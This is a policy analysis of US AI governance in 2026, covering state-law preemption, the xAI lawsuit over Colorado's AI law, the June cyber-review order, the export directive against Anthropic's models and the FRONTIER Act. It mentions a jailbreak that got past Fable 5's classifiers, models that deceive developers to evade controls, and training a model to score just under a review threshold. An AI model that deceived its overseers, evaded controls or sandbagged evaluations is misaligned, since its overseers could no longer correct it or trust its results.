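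The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. It proposed a policy statement in July, almost four months late, and took comments until the end of the month. The FTC argued that a law such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would also pursue companies that distort their models' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons.

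The State Attorneys General (2026) objected in their comment that the FTC wrongly implied that state and federal AI laws cannot coexist. A policy statement mostly announces how an agency reads the law, so a court would still have to agree before a state law was invalidated. The FTC's theory also has little bearing on laws that require developers to publish safety plans, because they don't require models to answer differently.

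### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The administration's one known court action under this policy concerned Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order singles out. That law required developers and users of AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the law before it took effect on June 30, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

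The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies guard against unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that it is unclear whether the new task force was responsible.

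Colorado has since replaced the law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. This is the most plausible success of Trump's order, but the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the order, and Proskauer described continuing efforts to amend it. The FTC was still using the old law as its example in July, after Colorado had passed the replacement.

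Companies can bring such cases without the president's help. In December 2025, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

### What the states did with their frontier laws

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the law's main requirements are that developers publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a new coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

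In November, eleven months after the order, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, after negotiations had made it similar to California's law. Most of the act's duties begin in 2027. Illinois legislators then passed a bill, almost unanimously, that would also require independent audits. Its sponsor dismissed the order, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent".

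States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. Federal pressure may still have deterred some bills. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked. A private call to a sponsor may stop a bill more easily than a lawsuit, but it leaves little evidence. The White House also has much less influence over Democratic legislatures such as California's.

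### The March framework and the two parties

The administration delivered its legislative recommendation, the four-page National Policy Framework, in March 2026. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a plan. The White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, stop states from regulating AI development, and protect children, intellectual property and free speech. It advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

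The order had ruled out proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, most data center matters, and how states buy and use AI. Those exceptions addressed some of the objections from 2025 but did not unite Republicans. According to IAPP, House Republicans had become more supportive of preemption, but the Senate remained the obstacle because members of both parties opposed limiting state laws without federal protections to replace them. Senator Josh Hawley objected that most of the states acting to protect children were Republican, and asked why his party would "cut their legs out from under them", in remarks quoted by The Washington Stand.

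Even if united, Republicans could not have passed the framework as an ordinary bill without Democratic votes. They held 53 Senate seats and needed seven more votes to end a filibuster. To win those votes, they had to offer Democrats something, and a light federal standard had little appeal to those who thought state laws were already too weak.

Most Democratic critics wanted a national law that set a floor, a minimum that states could exceed, whereas Trump wanted to stop states from going further. The coalition letter that ARI signed in September asked the Senate for a strong floor and urged it not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

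### The arguments over preemption

Trump's main argument was that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. This argument is more convincing for AI in hiring or lending than for frontier AI. Only a few states have frontier AI laws, and Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Those laws also apply mainly to a handful of very large companies that can afford lawyers. The burden would grow if other states wrote different rules.

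Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the expertise and legal authority to supervise frontier developers. California cannot realistically make xAI publish more than the minimal safety framework it now provides. Under the Illinois bill, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, and little would stop auditors from competing to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. But this argument supports adding federal rules, which Congress could do without removing the state ones.

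The case for keeping state laws rests partly on the fact that states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. A federal bargain that preempts state laws and looks adequate in 2026 could therefore become the permanent limit. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models may pose greater risks. State legislators can also respond to local harms that Congress ignores. Keeping state laws also preserves some of the pressure on Congress, because an industry that faces no state laws has less reason to accept federal ones.

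### What supporters of preemption had to offer

Supporters of preemption asked for less each time, and the most serious attempt offered much more in return.

| Date | Proposal | Duration | State laws overridden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | 10 years | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Removed by the Senate |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | 5 years | Similar, with more exemptions | Collapsed within a day |
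| December 2025 to March 2026 | Trump's order and framework | No end date | Laws in conflict with a light national standard, with exceptions | No statute |
| June 2026 | Draft by Obernolte and Trahan | 3 years | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Revised |
| December 2026 | The three main frontier bills | None | No stronger state laws | Pending |

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight. Obernolte accepted federal reporting and auditing requirements, and Trahan accepted preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

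Some commentators thought the draft would override only state frontier laws, roughly replacing them with federal duties on the same subjects. Bullock thought most AI safety advocates would have supported or stayed neutral on a bill that did only this, but doubted that courts would read the draft so narrowly. It defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training and safety evaluation. Judges might therefore strike down any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law was nominally about deployment.

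The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it had merely banned the sale of certain meat, but the Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state law requiring chatbot operators to protect children might be preempted if they could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted. Preemption that seemed limited to frontier developers could have turned child-safety groups against the bill.

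The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The state laws that the draft would replace cover those cases.

The timing of preemption was another problem. When the sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the institute also asked that preemption not begin until federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, companies could escape state law immediately while an agency spent years writing rules or never finished them.

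An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the dispute over preemption put federal legislation at risk. In October the same dispute arose over a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to change the wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so it also offered less in return for overriding state laws.

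By December, none of the three main frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The earlier bargaining example may help explain why. Preemption made a law between 40 and 45 possible because the senator at 60 wanted only 5 points of extra strictness in return. If new state laws led the senator to want 12 points instead, the senator would reject anything below 47. The president still wouldn't sign anything above 45, so no law would be acceptable to both.

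New state laws could also help a deal, because they make preemption more valuable to companies and to a president who sympathizes with those companies. The Democrats' victory in November is a simpler explanation for the December bills, since it gave Democratic sponsors less reason to offer Republicans a concession.

### Whether the order helped

The order looks like a failure if its purpose was to push senators toward a statute, because most of the pressure fell on states. If senators who opposed preemption did nothing, state laws would stay in force unless judges struck them down, so the order had barely changed the result of inaction. The threat to broadband money affected senators more directly, but a senator worried about losing it could try to protect it in a spending bill instead of voting for preemption. Farm-state members of Congress had faced a much harder choice in 1942, because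 Franklin Roosevelt was threatening to take away the price protection they wanted to keep.

Missed deadlines weakened the threat further. But senators had shown little fear of the order in November 2025, before anyone knew how slowly agencies would carry it out.

A more favorable reading is that Trump kept the push for preemption going after two defeats. He committed the White House to a proposal, and within six months a Democrat had put her name to a limited version of it. The June draft's focus on AI development matched one of the framework's recommendations, but the draft also gave a federal agency new power to write rules, against the framework's advice.

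The timing offers some support for this reading, but the people behind the draft had other reasons to act. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised soon after the Senate's July 2025 vote to keep working on preemption. Obernolte had backed it before the order and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, moved her to act. If her account is right, that announcement did more than Trump's order to bring a Democrat into the deal.

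State legislators may also deserve more credit than the president. The draft takes some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53, one of the laws that the president wanted to override. In the earlier cases of codification, Congress borrowed instead from programs that a president had set up.

The order may still have helped keep preemption on the House's agenda, but there is little sign that it persuaded any of the senators whose votes a bill would need. The sponsors of the December bills left preemption out, which made the bills more acceptable to Democrats but cost the sponsors much of their leverage over Trump, because preemption was the main thing he had asked Congress for.

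## The June 2026 review order and the export directive against Anthropic

With his order against state AI laws, Trump pressured the states but asked nothing of developers. In June 2026, his administration invited developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Ten days later, it used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models.

### From Mythos to a signed order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from wide release, citing the risk from its hacking abilities. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, but Mythos gave both sides a reason to talk. Axios reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17. Over the next ten weeks, the company worked with the Treasury, Commerce and several White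 House offices on the approach behind the June order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. It also added a requirement that officials consult the commerce secretary, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

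### How the review is supposed to work

The review covers only a model's cyberattack and defense capabilities. Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order does not define the term, and gives officials until August 1 to set the threshold.

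A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The early release to partners is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The 30 days run before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

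Every step of the review is optional. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find a model's risks. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing also covers any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios credits Sacks with securing this language. He wanted to prevent "regulatory capture", in which the biggest labs shape the rules to suit themselves.

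The clause only stops officials from citing the review section as authority for a licensing system. They can still use powers that Congress has given them in other laws, which Trump expressly preserved elsewhere in the order. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under export law without violating the order. A developer could not go to court to enforce the clause, because Trump also specified that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

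### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests for potentially harmful hacking help and block the answer.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received its approval to release it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). But the deadline for the benchmark and the framework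 was still almost two months away, so Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials spent much of Friday, June 12 on the phone with the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement also covered foreign employees in Anthropic's offices.

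Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

Officials gave several reasons for the directive. One told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the stand-off (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026). Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. A source told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had already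 used Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). A better classifier on Fable would address the jailbreak but not a leak of Mythos.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. IAPP quoted one calling the directive "a last resort after begging them for hours", and Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

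The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all frontier developers from releasing new ones.

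When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model tested could do that too, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreigners denied access to Fable could still use other models to do what this jailbreak let Fable do.

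The public evidence favors Anthropic on this technical point. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but it named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute quoted a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The suspicion about Mythos and China rests on an anonymous source, and none of this evidence shows whether it was justified.

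A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the AI testing center at NIST, which is also part of Commerce, carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later agreed that Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their view is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the concern was mainly about Mythos.

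### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce can demand an export licence only for an export. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, without Anthropic shipping its models abroad. The directive's legality therefore depends on whether Commerce could put these models under export control and whether letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which goes privately to one company and needs no public rulemaking. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, sometimes ahead of a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Kessler told the committee that Commerce doesn't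 need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments to issue a letter. Those departments do review applications for the licences a letter requires, so they would have reviewed any application from Anthropic alongside Commerce.

After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for excluding Canadians. The other comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. That power may be enough to bring the models under export controls, but it doesn't settle whether using them is an export.

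The deemed-export rule allowed Lutnick to restrict people inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the employer has exported it to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might treat as the export.

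| What Commerce controls | Whom this affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with building cyberattack tools | Foreign users who obtain them | Most answers are harmless, and Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

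Existing law fits the weights best, but controlling them alone would not have affected Fable's customers. It would also have hampered some of the engineers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. To stop all foreign use, Commerce had to rely on the weakest of the three theories.

Commerce's past rules make that theory harder to defend. In 2016 the department explained that a release must reveal the technology, so "potential access" is not enough. A person who prompts Fable sees its answer but not its weights, design or source code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

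The best defense of the directive may be the risk of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival could copy much of what the original model can do without seeing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is imperfect because the danger is real, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. But that danger would justify limits on mass querying much better than a ban that covers even a single question from a foreign employee.

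In January 2026 the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because existing controls generally do not reach such use. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, since members sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Still, Commerce has something to gain from a law, because with a clear statute it could stop foreign use of a model without stretching the word "export".

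The administration could have tried other legal routes. The 1977 emergency powers act reaches further than export law in some ways, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", an exemption that helped TikTok in 2020, and a model's answers arguably qualify. Commerce could also have used its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had abandoned a year earlier.

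Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. The Harvard essay, written after the text was available, called that basis "novel and uncertain". The letter's broad wording explains some of that difference, since Lutnick could have written a narrower letter about dangerous outputs. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never have to decide whether the legal basis was sound.

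### The terms for lifting the controls

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, after an interruption of almost three weeks.

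In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to lend staff and computing power for government testing, and to show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

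The June 2 order let developers choose whether to offer early access. After June 30, Anthropic risked new export controls if it stopped cooperating on future models. The company may well have been willing to do most of this anyway, since it had almost two years of experience with government testing, but it was no longer as free to change its mind.

It is hard to tell from the settlement which of the government's reasons had mattered most. The new classifier dealt with the jailbreak, but foreigners everywhere could use Fable again, and the public terms did not mention the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Lutnick announced the withdrawal in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), which said Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was awkward because the administration's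 own order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### OpenAI's limited preview

While the export directive still applied to Anthropic's models, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

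OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it began a limited preview and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI said it was going along because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

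NIST's AI center then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had approved a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. GPT-5.6 went public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth," according to Fortune (2026).

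The directive against Anthropic may be part of the reason OpenAI cooperated, but it can't be the whole reason, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been showing the White House its plans before June 12. Still, keeping a finished product from most of its customers was a much bigger concession than sharing plans, and OpenAI made it only after the directive. OpenAI's explanation also makes little sense unless it thought that refusing might delay the public release further.

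OpenAI's experience makes it less likely that the administration acted against Anthropic purely out of spite. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and a capability standard would explain why both companies faced restrictions. But there is also evidence of hostility. Officials denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also made a request to OpenAI but issued a legal order to Anthropic, although Anthropic's models were already on the market and officials said they had asked Anthropic first.

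### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went over the framework with several technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House then declined to publish it, so only participating companies would learn the details. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the White House also withheld the rest of the framework, which is unclassified according to The Next Web.

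Keeping the benchmarks secret is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers choose a model, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. It's harder to see why the administration needed to withhold the procedure for submitting a model or the rules protecting a developer's trade secrets. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs did not know whether it might apply to them.

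Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is a large gap if the framework is meant to keep dangerous hacking tools from spreading, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. The exclusion makes more sense if the White House mainly wanted to avoid burdening open-model developers.

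A month later, companies still did not know whom to contact in the government, who would review their models or exactly which ones were covered, according to Axios. One source summarized the definition by saying that developers would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licensing system. It says the threat of export controls makes refusal unrealistic. The think tank worries most that officials could play favorites, for example by secretly choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election, or by holding up one company's model while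 letting a competitor release its own.

The R Street Institute, on the free-market right, reached a similar conclusion. It described the directive as the mandatory preclearance that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary review. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the government had undermined its own program to promote AI exports by showing foreign customers that it could remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

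The critics agree more on the problem than on the solution. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. It wants Congress to grant presidents a temporary power to stop such models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. R Street wants rules predictable enough for other countries to build on American AI, and regards the power to switch models off as a danger in itself.

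The administration responds that every review is voluntary and that the companies decide when to release their models. Legally, this is mostly right. No statute requires a developer to apply for permission before a release, and there is no published standard that it can fail. After June 30, neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence.

But Kessler undercut that answer in his July testimony. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path set out in the June order (S&P Global). Because Kessler is in charge of export controls, a developer would be unwise to treat the review as optional after hearing this. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for developers with the most capable closed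 models, although the directive's legal weakness means one of them might refuse and win in court.

A licensing law would normally include criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Developers had none of these in June, and in this respect they have less protection than a formal licensing system would probably give them. Kessler described the controls as a step toward objective standards across the government. When asked whether public, industry-wide rules would follow, he said "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026).

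Members of Congress and companies must weigh any bill against what would happen without it, and these events changed that alternative. In May, a leading developer could assume that without a new law it would release its models when it liked. By July, it had to expect private negotiations with officials who had already forced one model off the market. Even a fairly strict statute could now give such a developer the clear criteria it lacked. On June 30, Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

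That preference predated the directive, however. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favoritism. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, which the administration could supply without Congress. Officials who can already get early access and delayed releases by asking have less reason to want a law that would bind them to criteria and deadlines.

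Developers of open models have little new reason to support a bill. The August framework does not cover them, and export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

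## How Congress responded between June and December 2026

Six months after Trump signed the June order, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but its members had written much tougher bills. The leading House proposal in June relied on published safety plans and outside audits. By early December, there were three bills that would have let the government block a dangerous model. The president's actions help explain some of the bills' contents, but much less about why members wrote them.

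### Two proposals that came before the directive

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to create a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department. Any developer above a set computing threshold would have had to submit its models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* was to give Congress data from real tests so that it could decide how to regulate. The senators may have been building on the voluntary testing that began under Biden in 2024, but they can't have taken the idea from Trump's order, which came more than eight months later.

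Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the order. Two more members from each party joined them. The sponsors had been negotiating for months, and the draft ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The sponsors used the order to argue for their draft. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an op-ed for Bloomberg Government, they wrote that people in industry and AI safety agreed the voluntary review was "an important step", but that many were asking "whether our laws can keep up". They wanted a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*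 (2026), summarized this as an argument that the order was insufficient. That inference is fair, but the sponsors put it more gently, perhaps because they would need Trump's signature.

The draft would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also have moved the center out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing auditors, according to Bullock. That month, a House Science Committee text (2026) proposed a similar body, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which Commerce would have to establish within 60 days of enactment.

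Leaders in both parties disliked the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Steve Scalise, who schedules House votes as majority leader, worried that it protected innovation too little and wanted it to override more state laws, according to Akin Gump. The House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support the draft. Ted Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said it was "not something that would work" and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year (AM 860 The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). The White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

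Trahan also faced pressure in her home state of Massachusetts, where Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported.

### The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

On July 23 the same six members introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described it as part of the broader June framework. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause mainly to new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. They had also expanded the definition of a critical safety incident to include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing from the June draft. Criticism of the draft explains these changes better than the president's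 actions do.

Another change looks much more like a response to the administration. The July bill gave the commerce secretary the power to stop a model, with limits that Trahan's office set out in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Bullock's list of the June draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk did not include such a power, and Bullock wanted somewhat stronger federal authority.

Under the July bill, the secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to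 justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The directive against Anthropic in June had come with none of these protections. But the bill would not necessarily have shortened the shutdown, since the export controls lasted less than three weeks, well within the 45 days of a provisional order. The bill would have made more difference to the reasons Lutnick had to give. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, those flaws would not have come close to meeting that definition. Suspected Chinese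 access to Mythos might have been a better reason.

The bill also made this procedure "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors were trying to reassert Congress's authority, and three of the six were Republicans seeking to limit a Republican administration. But the clause left a large gap, because it did not cover restrictions imposed for other reasons. Lutnick had cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models. Another secretary could cite the same danger, rely on export law again and argue that the exclusive procedure did not apply. A judge might then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, and the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already disagreed on that question.

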